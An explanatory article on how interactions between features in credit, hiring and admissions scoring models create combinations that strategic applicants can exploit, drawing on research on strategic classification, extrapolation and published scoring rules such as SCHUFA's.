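# How feature interactions let people exploit scoring and decision models

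## Scores, features and interactions

A scoring model is a rule or a trained statistical model that turns facts about a person, a firm or a transaction into a number, which an organisation uses to make a decision. Lenders score loan applicants, some governments score would-be immigrants, and health programmes score patients to predict what their care will cost. Each input, such as an income, a test result or a diagnosis, is called a feature. Many scores have a cut-off, the value at which the decision changes. People who want a favourable decision can try to change their features, and sometimes making two changes together improves the score by much more than the sum of their separate effects. This happens when the features interact, meaning that the effect of one on the score depends on the value of the other.

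### How a score becomes a decision

Consumer credit is a good example of how scoring works. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2022) defines a credit scoring system as one that evaluates an applicant's creditworthiness "mechanically", and the Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) describes how developers build one. They collect the records of past borrowers, some of whom defaulted, and divide each continuous feature into ranges. For example, they might divide credit utilization, the balance a person owes divided by the credit limit, into below 50 percent, 50 to 90 percent, and above 90 percent. They use statistical analysis to assign points to each range, and an applicant's score is the sum of the points for the ranges they fall into, typically over eight to fifteen features. Each lender sets its own cut-off.

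*Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026) contains a small example scorecard for a public dataset of 150,000 borrowers. It uses five features, and more points mean more risk. A borrower who reaches 10 points, which corresponds to a risk of serious delinquency above 10 percent, is flagged and may be reviewed further.

### Additive scores and the mixed difference

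A score is additive when each feature contributes its own amount, whatever the values of the others. One can check this for any two changes, A and B, with four scores:

mixed difference = (score with both) − (score with A only) − (score with B only) + (score with neither)

If the score is additive, the result is zero. The numbers below come from an example in *Beyond Interaction Scores* (Gao and Sun, 2026).

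| | Additive score, without B | Additive score, with B | Interacting score, without B | Interacting score, with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without A | 100 | 120 | 100 | 120 |
| With A | 70 | 90 | 70 | 130 |

In the left-hand score, B adds 20 points in both rows, so the mixed difference is 90 − 70 − 120 + 100 = 0. The right-hand score differs in only one cell, which makes the mixed difference 130 − 70 − 120 + 100 = 40. Under that score, someone who starts at 100 loses 30 points by making change A alone and gains 20 by making change B alone. If the effects simply added, making both changes would lose 10 points, but it gains 30. Someone who tried only A would see the score fall and conclude that the change was a mistake.

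The mixed difference depends on which four cells are compared. Gao and Sun's full table has a middle row, with scores of 90 and 110, and the mixed difference between the first row and that one is zero in both versions. An interaction can therefore be limited to part of a table. To measure interaction across a whole table, Gao and Sun remove what each feature does alone by subtracting the row average and column average from every cell, then adding back the average of the entire table. What remains is the interaction. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (2021) defines an interaction as any non-additive effect, so it doesn't have to be a multiplication, and three or more features can share one.

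Whether two features interact also depends on the scale. Logistic regression, the usual method behind credit scorecards, adds up contributions to the log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of an outcome. If an applicant starts at log-odds of −2 and two features add 1 each, the log-odds are −2 with neither feature, −1 with either one and 0 with both, so the mixed difference is zero. The corresponding probabilities are roughly 12, 27, 27 and 50 percent, which have a mixed difference of 8 percentage points. Gao and Sun measure interactions on the model's own additive scale, so they don't count interactions that come only from converting to probabilities. The conversion keeps applicants in the same order, so it doesn't change any decision made at a cut-off.

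### Dependence in the score, in the data and in the cost

An interaction in the score is a property of the scoring rule, so anyone who has the rule can compute it. Features also depend on one another in the data, regardless of the model. The Federal Reserve Board notes that credit characteristics tend to correlate, so one that predicts well alone may add little when combined with the others. Some features are related by arithmetic. Utilization, for example, is the balance divided by the limit, so a person who gets a higher limit lowers their utilization without repaying anything. One act can therefore change several features and earn points for each, even when the score has no interactions.

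König, Günther and von Luxburg's *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (2024) uses house prices to distinguish interactions between features from dependencies in the data. Longitude and latitude interact because each is of limited use alone, but together they are very informative, since they fix the location. Closeness to the ocean is useful alone, but a model that has the coordinates can do without it because it depends on them. Interactions and dependencies can hide each other. In an example that König and colleagues construct, two features have a correlation of 0.5 and the outcome contains a strong product term, yet each feature explains half the variation in the outcome and the pair explains all of it, exactly as two independent, additive features would. An analyst who knows only how well features predict, singly and together, therefore cannot tell whether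 they interact.

The costs of changing features can interact too. Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh (2026), in *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty*, use the example cost 3v₁² + 2v₁v₂ + 6v₂², where v₁ and v₂ are the amounts by which a person shifts two features. Raising the first by one unit costs 3 and raising the second by one unit costs 6, but raising both costs 11 instead of 9, and raising one while lowering the other costs only 7. The 2 added or subtracted is again a mixed difference, this time in the cost. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, allow for such interactions with a matrix that has an entry for every pair of behaviours. A sufficiently negative entry means that faking one behaviour makes the other easier to fake. Order may matter as well. *Ordered Counterfactual Explanation by Mixed-Integer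 Linear Optimization* (2020) makes the cost of each change depend on the changes that came before it.

Interacting costs can alter behaviour even when the score has no interactions. Alhanouti and colleagues simulated applicants facing a linear rule, which scores each feature separately. In one set of runs with interacting costs, manipulation by unqualified applicants was higher in three of four comparisons, and lower in the fourth, than in runs with a separate cost for each feature. So if many applicants make the same two changes together, that does not prove that the score rewards the pair, because the two changes may simply be easy to make together.

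### Where interactions in a score come from

Designers add some interactions deliberately, for instance by giving extra points to a candidate who holds two particular qualifications. Others are side effects of a cap. If two certificates are worth 30 points each and the rule caps the total at 40, the mixed difference is 40 − 30 − 30 + 0 = −20. Either-or rules also create negative interactions. *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues, 2022) describes a school that gives a diploma to any student who meets at least one of several criteria, so meeting another adds nothing. A negative interaction like this lets people choose the easiest of several routes, but does not reward them for combining changes.

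A floor can have the opposite effect, making two items worth more together than the sum of what each earns alone. *How does this interaction affect me?* (2020) gives the example of a function that returns the sum of two inputs when the sum is positive and zero otherwise. The function is not additive, even though the sum inside it is. If a rule adds up two items worth 40 points each, subtracts 50 and allows no score below zero, either item alone earns nothing, but the two together earn 30.

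A less obvious source of feature interactions is fitting separate scorecards to different groups of borrowers. According to the Federal Reserve Board, the Classic version of the FICO score, the most widely used US credit score, had ten scorecards in 2007, and the NextGen version had eighteen. The weights generally differ between scorecards, so any feature that determines a person's scorecard interacts with the features whose weights differ, even though each scorecard is itself additive.

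Trained models can learn interactions that nobody wrote into them. A decision tree sends each record through a series of yes-or-no tests. XGBoost is a software library that builds models from many trees. Its documentation page *Feature Interaction Constraints* explains that features on the same path interact, because a lower test applies only to records that took a particular branch above it. In the page's example, a record receives a contribution of +1.3 only after three tests on three different features. Trees with a single test each cannot capture interactions, so their sum is an ordinary points system. *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores* (2026) builds additive scores this way. In a neural network, interactions form at the hidden units, according to *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* (2017). Each unit combines several inputs and passes the result through a non-linear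 function, often the floor at zero described above.

Some of the interactions a model learns are noise. Gao and Sun observe that a fitted model has some interaction on nearly every pair of features, even when the data contain none. An applicant who happens on a spurious interaction still gets the points.

Flexible models tend to predict better. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites a 2015 benchmark of 41 classifiers by Lessmann and colleagues, in which ensembles (models that combine many smaller ones) gained 3 to 5 points of AUC. AUC measures how well a model ranks defaulters apart from repayers. The paper also reports that logistic regression is still the standard in regulated retail lending. So, segmentation aside, the ordinary loan scorecard is probably not the first place to look for interactions that people exploit.

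### What a cut-off does to an additive score

Combinations can decide the outcome even when the score is additive. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) includes a loan scorecard with 17 possible points that flags a borrower as a likely default at 11. High total interest received counts for 5 points, low total payment for another 5, and five other conditions for 1 or 2 each. A borrower with only 1 point, for high income, would reach 6 with either of the five-point conditions and 11 with both, so only the combination triggers the flag. The mixed difference is 11 − 6 − 6 + 1 = 0 in points, but 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 in decisions, where a flag counts as 1 and no flag as 0.

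The Federal Reserve Board contrasts scoring with judgmental lending, in which an application may have to clear a series of separate hurdles and can fail at any of them. Under a score, strength in one area can offset weakness in another. Strategic users, meaning anyone who chooses or alters inputs to get a better decision, can exploit this offsetting even when the score has no interactions. Removing every interaction from a score therefore might not stop applicants from assembling combinations that land just past the cut-off. Interactions change which combinations succeed, and they can curve the boundary between acceptance and rejection.

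### The game between designer and user

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models the contest as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury first publishes a rule f, which assigns +1 (accept) or −1 (reject) to every possible case. Contestant knows the rule and starts with a case x, which they may swap for another case y at a manipulation cost c(x, y). Contestant's payoff is f(y) − c(x, y).

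Going from rejection to acceptance is worth 2, the distance from −1 to +1, so the best response is easy to state when staying put is free. If the rule already accepts x, do nothing. Otherwise find the cheapest case that the rule accepts, and move there if the cost is below 2. Write Δ(x) for the case that results. Jury's payoff is the probability that

h(x) = f(Δ(x)),

where h is the correct decision. The correct decision depends on the original case and the actual decision on the altered one. The function f(Δ(x)), the decision each original case ends up with after users have responded, is the effective classifier. The exploitable region is the set of unqualified cases from which an affordable manipulation reaches acceptance.

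Hardt and colleagues illustrate this with school admissions. The number of books in the parents' home correlates strongly with success at school, so an admissions model might use it. Parents who find this out can fill an attic with unread books, and going from 50 books to 100 costs them the price of the extra 50.

The scores in the earlier table can be used in the same game. Suppose the cut-off is 125 and an unqualified applicant starts at 100. No combination of A and B reaches the cut-off under the additive score, but the two together reach 130 under the interacting score. If each change costs 0.9, the pair costs 1.8, and the applicant makes both. If making both costs an extra 0.3, the total is 2.1, and the applicant stays at 100. Whether an interaction in the score leads to exploitation therefore depends on the cost of the combination as well as the points.

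Even a simple cost function determines whether lowering one feature can offset the cost of raising another. The linear cost in Hardt and colleagues' paper allows this because it adds up the costs of all the changes before replacing a negative total with zero. Ahmadi and colleagues instead replace negative costs with zero for each feature separately, which prevents the offset.

The basic game also assumes that Contestant knows the full rule, whereas users of real systems often have to work it out. In the game, Jury knows the costs and can choose f with Contestant's response in mind. Methods of training against manipulation start from this idea.

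### Manipulation, improvement and Goodhart's law

Some responses to a score are manipulation, but others are real improvement. Ahmadi and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant who changes how they spend on different credit cards. This is manipulation because it may raise the score without making the applicant better able to repay. An applicant who takes a money-management course may become a better borrower, which is improvement. In their linear model, each feature belongs to one type or the other. Whether a person is truly qualified after responding depends on the original values of the manipulable features and the new values of the rest.

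Manipulation in this sense need not be dishonest. Alhanouti and colleagues count both hiring a tutor to learn test tricks and cheating on the test as manipulation, since neither changes whether the student can graduate. Hardt and colleagues' game does not account for real improvement. It judges accuracy on the original case, so a loan to the applicant who took the course and became creditworthy would count as an error.

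Goodhart's law, which Björkegren and colleagues trace to Goodhart's 1975 work, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Hardt and colleagues take the law to suggest that a classifier would lose all its accuracy if it were open to public scrutiny. In their own game, however, a published measure fails only to the extent that unqualified people find it worthwhile to manipulate it, and a feature that is too hard to fake stays useful. The law also applies without feature interactions, as in the example of the unread books, which has only one feature.

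## How an interaction creates a region worth exploiting

An interaction adds routes to acceptance that nobody would find by looking at each feature separately.

### The exploitable region

Lechner and Urner (2022), in *Learning Losses for Strategic Classification*, write γ for the value of a favourable decision to the person who gets it. They draw an arrow from each case x to every case x′ that a person could reach without giving up more than γ. Once this manipulation graph is drawn, the exact amount given up for each move no longer matters. *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification* (2024) also uses a manipulation graph.

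Let q(x) be 1 for a qualified person and 0 for an unqualified one, and let f(x) be 1 if the rule accepts x. In these symbols the exploitable region is

E = { x : q(x) = 0, f(x) = 0, and some x′ has f(x′) = 1 and c(x, x′) ≤ γ },

where the move from x to x′ is a manipulation, so it leaves q unchanged. Each person in E is an error that the effective classifier makes and the original rule does not.

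Lechner and Urner's measure, the strategic loss, is broader than E. It counts every wrong decision, and also every rejected person who has an arrow leading to acceptance, whether or not they are qualified. E leaves out qualified people who must manipulate to get the right decision, but Lechner and Urner count them because having to manipulate burdens them too.

### Two changes that pay only together

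Suppose a lender uses two yes-or-no features, A and B, that applicants can buy without becoming any better at repaying. A might be a registered business and B a short online certificate. In the lender's past records, people who had both were unusually reliable, so the fitted score is

score = 10A + 10B + 25AB,

with a cut-off of 40. An applicant with neither feature scores 0, one with either feature scores 10, and one with both scores 45. The mixed difference is 45 − 10 − 10 + 0 = 25.

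Suppose each change costs 6 and approval is worth 15. An applicant who starts with neither feature and buys only one pays 6, scores 10 and isn't approved. Buying both costs 12 and brings approval, for a profit of 3. An applicant who already has A needs only B, so they pay 6 and make a profit of 9. This is reinforcement, where each change makes the other more valuable.

If 10 percent of unqualified applicants have A, 10 percent have B, and the two are independent, then 81 percent have neither and 18 percent have exactly one. Both groups are in the exploitable region. The remaining 1 percent have both and pass without changing anything. If the price of each change rises from 6 to 8, making both changes costs 16, which is more than approval is worth, so the 81 percent leave the region. The 18 percent remain because they need only one change.

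Without the interaction term, the pair would earn 20 points and nobody could pass this way. An additive score that gave 22.5 points for each feature would also total 45 and be just as rewarding to exploit, but the exploit would be easier to notice. Anyone who tested A and B separately could add the results and see that the pair passes, whereas under the interacting score the same tests would lead them to expect a total of 20.

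A statistical summary can also miss the route. *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (Marichal and Mathonet, 2010) gives a formula for the best approximation of a function by a simpler one. "Best" means the smallest average squared error, with each combination weighted by how often it occurs. The paper is about players who join coalitions independently, but the same mathematics applies to features that occur independently. If A and B each occur in 10 percent of records, the formula adds a tenth of the interaction to each feature's own weight, 10 + 0.1 × 25 = 12.5, and sets the constant to −0.1 × 0.1 × 25 = −0.25.

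| Features | Share of records | Actual score | Best additive approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 81% | 0 | −0.25 |
| One | 18% | 10 | 12.25 |
| Both | 1% | 45 | 24.75 |

The approximation accounts for about 85 percent of the variation in the score, but it is 20 points too low for records with both A and B, the combination that matters. This adds little to the average error because few records have both features. Even if half the records had A and half had B, the approximation would give the pair 38.75, still below the cut-off. An analyst who used it to describe the lender's score would wrongly conclude that A and B could never get anyone approved, although that would be true if the lender used the approximation as its score.

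### Offsetting a bad feature

Compensation occurs when a cheap feature cancels the penalty for a serious fault. Suppose a score starts at 50, loses 30 points for a recent missed payment, gains 5 for a budgeting certificate, and gains another 25 if an applicant with a missed payment also has the certificate. The cut-off is 45. An applicant with a clean record scores 50, or 55 with the certificate. An applicant who missed a payment scores 20, but the certificate raises that to 50, which is above the cut-off. If the certificate costs 6 and approval is worth 15, the applicant makes a profit of 9.

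A model could learn this from data that nobody had manipulated. In the past, perhaps only borrowers who were getting their finances in order took the course after missing a payment. Once applicants know about the 30 points, anyone who missed a payment has a reason to take the course.

An additive score could also offset the missed payment, but only by giving 30 points to everyone with the certificate, and the designer would notice such a large weight on a minor certificate. With the interaction, the certificate adds 30 points for applicants who have missed a payment and 5 for those who haven't. If one applicant in ten has missed a payment, the average gain is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 30 = 7.5 points. That average looks harmless, even though the applicants who gain most are the ones the score was supposed to screen out.

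### When a good feature lowers the score

An interaction can also reverse a feature's effect. Suppose a hiring model gives 20 points to an applicant with neither experience nor a degree, 40 for experience alone, 35 for a degree alone and 30 for both, perhaps because people with both used to leave quickly. If an applicant needs 40 points to pass, someone with both can pass simply by leaving the degree off the form.

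*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) describes a credit example in which more debt makes applicants less attractive at low incomes but more attractive at higher ones. A low earner then gains by hiding a debt, and a high earner gains by taking on one they do not need. *Avoiding Resentment Via Monotonic Fairness* (2019) describes a student whom a school would have accepted if their test score had been lower. This reversal appeared when the designers trained the model to accept different groups at equal rates.

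Someone who takes advantage of a reversal is in the exploitable region only if the model's original decision was correct. If the hiring model wrongly rejects people with both experience and a degree, an applicant who hides the degree is correcting its mistake.

Hiding information can also harm people who have hidden nothing. In *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data*, Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues (2020) consider a college that receives results from two entrance tests, the SAT and the ACT, each of which can be high, low or missing. The college would like to accept applicants who took only the ACT and scored high, and reject those with a high ACT and a low SAT. But the second group can withhold the SAT and look the same as the first. Given the proportions in the example, the college makes the fewest errors by rejecting everyone who reports only a high ACT, including those who never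 took the SAT. Krishnaswamy and colleagues call a classifier truthful if hiding a feature never gets an applicant a better decision. An additive score can also fail to be truthful, for example if it deducts more for a low result than for a missing one.

Leaving out an interaction can cause a reversal as well. Chen and Ye (2023), in *How to Address Monotonicity for Model Risk Management?*, fitted several models to Give Me Some Credit, a public dataset of borrowers. They looked at how many times each borrower had been 30–59 days, 60–89 days, and 90 or more days late. One of the models was additive, with a constraint that made longer delays count for more when the counts were equal. These are its contributions to predicted default risk:

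| Number of times | 30–59 days late | 60–89 days late | 90+ days late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.2 |

Suppose a borrower has been 60–89 days late once and 90 or more days late once, and is now 30 days behind on another payment. If they pay now, their risk score is 0.8 + 1.4 + 1.7 = 3.9. If they wait another month, it is 0 + 1.7 + 1.7 = 3.4, so they get a better score by paying later. This happens because a second delay of 60–89 days adds only 0.3, whereas a first delay of 30–59 days adds 0.8. When Chen and Ye let the three delay counts interact and required longer delays always to count for more, paying now gave 3.1 and waiting gave 3.2. The AUC barely changed, from 80.0 to 80.2 percent, so a check of predictive accuracy would not have revealed the problem. An earlier paper, *Monotonic Neural Additive Models* (2022), found a cruder case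 in an additive model without such constraints, where a customer who had not paid within 30 days did better by waiting until 60–89 days.

### Gates and caps

A gate is a condition that must hold before other features count. Suppose a lender gives 15 points for each of up to three trade references, but only to applicants with a registered business, and the cut-off is 40. Registering costs 6, obtaining a reference costs 6, and approval is again worth 15. An unqualified applicant who already has three references scores 0 before registering and 45 after, for a profit of 9. One with two references must register and obtain a third, which leaves a profit of 3. One with a single reference would have to spend 18, more than approval is worth, and so doesn't try. Registration adds 45 points for a person with three references but nothing for a person with none, so a test on a typical applicant might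 show no effect.

Under a cap, people can choose the easiest way to earn the points, and the savings can be large. Suppose four certificates are worth 20 points each, the rule caps their total at 40, which is also the cut-off, and passing is worth 15 to an applicant. The certificates cost 3, 5, 9 and 12. Two at the average price would cost 14.50 and leave almost no profit, so a designer who checked the average might think the rule was safe. But applicants will buy the two cheapest for 8 and make 7. If the cap were 30, applicants could not reach the cut-off with certificates alone.

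### Combinations that the training data lack

If four features are independent and each occurs in 10 percent of records, about one record in 10,000 has all four. A model still scores that combination, and the result depends on how it extrapolates from other records.

Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, show how this happens in a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. They simulated an outcome that depended on one feature, x₁, plus a little noise. A second feature, x₂, had no effect on the outcome but had a correlation of 0.9 with x₁. The forest's predictions depended mainly on x₁ where there were data, but they also varied with x₂ in the empty corners, where one feature was high and the other low. A tree divides the feature space into boxes and predicts the average outcome in each box. A box that covers an empty corner has to extend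 into a neighbouring corner to contain any data, so it uses the average from there.

Suppose x₂ has no effect on the outcome, and the average outcome is 0.1 where both features are low and 0.9 where both are high. The forest should predict about 0.1 for a person with a low x₁ and a high x₂. If half the trees use the average from one neighbouring corner and half from the other, the forest predicts 0.5. The person has gained 0.4 by raising x₂.

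Strategic users are likely to end up in these regions with little data. The two features rise and fall together among honest people, so someone who fakes only the one that is easier to fake creates a combination that the data hardly contain. The model's prediction for that combination may be too high or too low, and people can exploit it only if they can find out which.

Other kinds of model behave differently outside the range of their training data. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) shows that networks built from the floor-at-zero function described earlier soon become linear there, along any straight line out from the origin. If the score is rising by 2 points per unit at the edge of the data, a user who goes 10 units further gains about 20 points that no training record supports. *TabularMath* (2026) points out that tree ensembles can't predict above the largest value in their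 training data. This caps the score, but it doesn't prevent exploitation when the cut-off is well below the cap.

Additive models are safer under some conditions. Dong and Ma (2023) prove in *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains* that these models can extrapolate to new combinations of features if each feature's own distribution hardly changes and the features are not too strongly correlated. Dong and Ma describe their assumptions as stylized.

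No such guarantee can hold if the missing combination has an interaction of its own. Chen and Ye give an example in which the true probability of default is 0.3 for a borrower with one delay of more than 60 days, 0.2 for one delay of 30–59 days, 0.35 for one of each, and 0.4 for two delays of more than 60 days. If no borrower in the data has one of each, an additive model can fit every record perfectly and still predict 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 for that combination. A borrower with one of each can then lower their predicted risk from 0.5 to 0.4 by letting the shorter delay run past 60 days. Chen and Ye add that the mistake may never show up in later data, because borrowers will avoid the combination that would expose it.

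### Movement towards a curved boundary

The examples so far have used a few yes-or-no features. When features vary continuously, a boundary separates the cases a model accepts from those it rejects, and interactions can make that boundary curve. *Strategic Classification with Non-Linear Classifiers* (Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld, 2025) studies this case. In its main setting, acceptance is worth α, and the cost of a change is the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between the old and new features. A person the model rejects moves to the nearest accepted point if it is at most α away.

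With a linear rule, everyone who moves goes in the same direction, at right angles to the boundary. The effective classifier has the same straight boundary, shifted by α. A designer who knows α can raise the cut-off by α and, in principle, recover all the accuracy the rule had before anyone responded.

An interaction leads different people to change their features in different proportions. Suppose A and B in the lender's score are amounts instead of yes-or-no features. With the rule 10A + 10B ≥ 40, everyone who moves raises both by the same amount. With the term 25AB added, the boundary passes through A = 2, B = 1/3. Near that point, another unit of B adds 10 + 25 × 2 = 60 points and another unit of A adds about 18, so people heading there raise B by about 3.3 units for each unit of A. People heading for the opposite end, where A = 1/3 and B = 2, do the reverse, and no single change to the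 cut-off makes up for both.

Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld describe the change in the boundary's shape with its curvature, κ. The curvature of a circle is 1 divided by its radius. They count it as positive where the boundary bends around the accepted cases, and as negative where it bends around the rejected ones. At an ordinary smooth point, the effective curvature is

κ_Δ = κ / (1 + ακ).

The formula follows from what happens to circles. A round acceptance region of radius r grows to radius r + α, since everyone within α of it can get in. A round rejection pocket shrinks to r − α, since everyone within α of its edge can get out. With α = 1:

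| Original boundary | κ | κ_Δ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance region of radius 0.5 | 2 | 0.67 | Grows to radius 1.5 |
| Straight line | 0 | 0 | Shifts by 1 |
| Rejection pocket of radius 2 | −0.5 | −1 | Shrinks to radius 1 |
| Rejection pocket of radius 0.5 | −2 | None | Disappears |

The formula applies only when κ is at least −1/α. Where the boundary bends more sharply around rejected cases, it doesn't affect the final decisions, because people on both sides of it end up accepted. If a rejection pocket of any shape fits inside a ball of radius α, everyone in it can step out and be accepted. A designer who patches a model by rejecting a small area around one known trick may therefore achieve nothing.

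Small acceptance regions are a bigger problem. Suppose an interaction creates a circular acceptance region of radius 0.1, surrounded by rejected points. With α = 1, people can reach it from anywhere within 1.1 of its center, an area 121 times the size of the region. A validation set might contain no one inside the original region, while many unqualified people are close enough to reach it.

Larger regions can also change shape. A narrow strip of rejection between two acceptance regions disappears, and the acceptance regions merge. If the strip connected two large rejection regions, those regions become separate. Where an acceptance region has a sharp corner, the effective boundary is rounded.

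### Why flexible models lose their universality

A universal approximator is a class of models that can match almost any boundary as closely as desired if the model is large enough. Many kinds of neural network are universal approximators, as are gradient boosting machines such as those XGBoost builds. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld prove that no such class remains universal once people respond strategically.

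If the effective classifier accepts a person, the model accepts some point within α of them, and everyone else within α of that point can move there too. Every acceptance region in the effective classifier therefore contains a ball of radius α. If the qualified people all lie in a ball of radius 0.9α with unqualified people just outside, no model of any size can accept the first group and reject the second. For similar reasons, the effective classifier cannot have very narrow acceptance strips, sharp corners around accepted cases, or boundaries that curve around them with curvature κ above 1/α.

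The loss of accuracy can be severe. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld place people at equal intervals along a line, alternately qualified and unqualified. A wavy boundary separates them perfectly if nobody moves. If people do move, no model's accuracy can exceed 0.5 + 1/⌊2α + 1⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down. This limit is 70 percent for α = 2 and about 55 percent for α = 10. In another example, each qualified person has an unqualified neighbour very close on either side. No model can do better than rejecting everyone, which is right for two people in three. Both examples are extreme by design, so they show what is possible but not how often it happens.

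Strategic behaviour can also change how complex a class of models is. The usual measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that models in the class can label in every possible way. In one of Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld's constructions, it falls from infinity to zero. Each model rejects only cases in some set of tiny pockets, and strategic behaviour makes all the pockets disappear. The class becomes trivial to learn because every model in it then accepts everybody. Complexity can also rise, for instance when separate acceptance regions grow until they overlap. For classes that stay the same when the inputs are rescaled, including most neural networks, a finite VC dimension can't fall, because the cases can always be spread so far apart that moving isn't worthwhile for anyone.

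### What the experiments found

Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld's first experiment measured how strategic behaviour changes the boundary. They generated random polynomial classifiers of degree 1 to 10 in two features, each between −100 and 100, and varied α from 2 to 40. For each classifier, they computed the effective boundary on a grid and looked for the lowest-degree polynomial that fitted it well. When α was small, the degree hardly changed. As α grew, fitting the effective boundary required a higher degree than the original, because strategic movement created sharp kinks. At the largest values of α, the degree was still higher for simple classifiers but dropped considerably for complex ones, because much of their boundary had disappeared. These results contradicted their initial expectation that strategic behaviour would simply smooth out a complicated rule.

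The second experiment measured the highest accuracy that any effective classifier could reach on 50 cases, 25 qualified and 25 unqualified, drawn from two overlapping bell-shaped distributions. Without strategic behaviour, this maximum is always 100 percent, because an unrestricted model can fit every case. With strategic behaviour, it fell as the two groups overlapped more, and it fell further for larger α. When the overlap was large, the best non-linear rule was still much more accurate than the best linear one, so flexible models keep some of their advantage, at least on this small synthetic dataset. These maximums are upper limits for cases the model has already seen, so a real model would do worse on new cases.

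Evidence from real records is limited. Geary, Gao and Gouk (2025), in *Computing Strategic Responses to Non-Linear Classifiers*, simulated responses on the Give Me Some Credit dataset. They found feasible changes to the inputs that reversed the decision for 49 percent of records under a linear model and 61 percent under a small neural network. The two models differ in more than their interactions, so the gap can't be attributed to interactions alone.

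### Where the results depend on distance and knowledge

The curvature formula, the 1/α limit and the rounded corners all depend on Euclidean cost. If cost is instead the sum of a person's changes, the points within reach form a diamond, and an acceptance region with flat sides keeps them but gains extra corners. The argument about minimum size needs only a fixed set of possible moves, so it still applies, but the smallest possible acceptance region becomes a diamond instead of a ball. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld's limit on how complex flat-sided regions can become holds whether cost is Euclidean, the sum of the changes, or the largest single change.

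Euclidean cost also makes combinations cheaper. In the lender example, two changes at 6 each cost 12 when added, but their Euclidean cost is 6 × √2, or about 8.5. The profit from the pair rises from 3 to 6.5, and the pair stays worthwhile until each change costs about 10.6 instead of 7.5. A study that assumes Euclidean cost therefore also assumes a discount for changing several features together, which may not exist.

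Curvature is not defined for yes-or-no features, so the manipulation graph is the better tool for them. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld cite a result from *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification* that if each person has at most k possible moves, the VC dimension grows by a factor of at most roughly log k.

Like the basic game, all of these results assume that people know the model and respond to it perfectly. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) calls full knowledge a strong assumption, though most papers in the field make it. Lechner and Urner mention an argument that observed behaviour does not support the assumption of perfect responses. Even someone with a complete copy of a non-linear model may be unable to work out the exact best response. *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical* (Geary, Gao and Gouk, 2026) describes this problem as intractable in general.

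## How users learn which combinations pay

People who don't know the whole scoring rule can read about it, try things out, look at what happened to others or ask for advice. Whichever they do, they tend to learn about single features sooner than about pairs.

### How many trials a pair takes

Suppose an applicant can make any of 12 yes-or-no changes and sees the score after each attempt. If the score is additive, the applicant can try no changes, then each change alone, and work out the score of every combination by adding the effects. This takes 13 trials. If pairs can interact, the applicant must also try each of the 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs, which brings the total to 79 trials. Interactions among three changes would take another 220.

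An applicant who sees only the decision learns less. In the earlier lender example, only changes A and B together bring approval, so making either one alone leads to rejection, just as a worthless change would. An applicant who suspects that one of the 66 pairs works and tries them in random order needs 33.5 trials on average to find it.

A faster way for the applicant to find the pair is to make all 12 changes at once, then undo them one at a time, restoring any whose removal leads to rejection. This takes 13 trials, provided that no change lowers the score. It is easy for someone who only has to type different figures into a form. But in the lender example, where each change costs 6 and approval is worth 15, making all 12 changes for real would cost 72. How easily people find pairs therefore depends heavily on the cost of each trial.

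A real application can also change the features a user is trying to test. In *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv) reports that some German consumers who complained about their credit scores said companies' credit inquiries count against them. A simulator avoids this problem. SCHUFA, a credit bureau that holds data on about 68 million people in Germany, launched a free one in 2022, according to The Paypers' *Schufa launches score simulator for credit rating transparency* (2022).

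### Published rules

People don't need trial and error to learn a scoring rule when an organisation publishes all of it. In March 2026 SCHUFA introduced a score that people can calculate themselves. It uses 12 criteria in place of about 250 data points, according to PwC Legal, and anyone with no payment disruptions gets 264 of the maximum 999 points for that alone. SCHUFA explains that the points for each criterion are added together, so the criteria do not interact and a person can consider each one separately. Many companies still use the older scores. SCHUFA's *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score* reports that about 25 percent had switched and that SCHUFA expected about half to have done so by the end of 2026.

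People have responded to the new score without always understanding it well. Some told consumer advisers that they felt forced to consider their score before switching provider or signing a contract. Others could not find out why their score had fallen. vzbv selected these cases because they were striking, so they don't show how common either experience is.

Some governments publish points tables for would-be immigrants that give extra points for particular pairs of features, so readers have to check the pairs as well as the single features. Other organisations publish only how much each feature matters, which leaves out interactions.

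Even accurate information about single features can mislead people. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024) asked 100 people to help a relative prepare a college application. Participants had 10 hours to divide between two or four features, such as a resume and a cover letter. A bar chart showed them the true weight of each feature in an AI system's prediction. Each of the first four hours spent on a feature raised it by 5 points, each of the next four by 2.5, and each further hour by 1.

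| Features shown | Participants | Gave an optimal answer |
|---|---|---|
| Two, similar weights | 27 | 21 |
| Four, similar weights | 25 | 14 |
| Two, unequal weights | 24 | 5 |
| Four, unequal weights | 24 | 1 |

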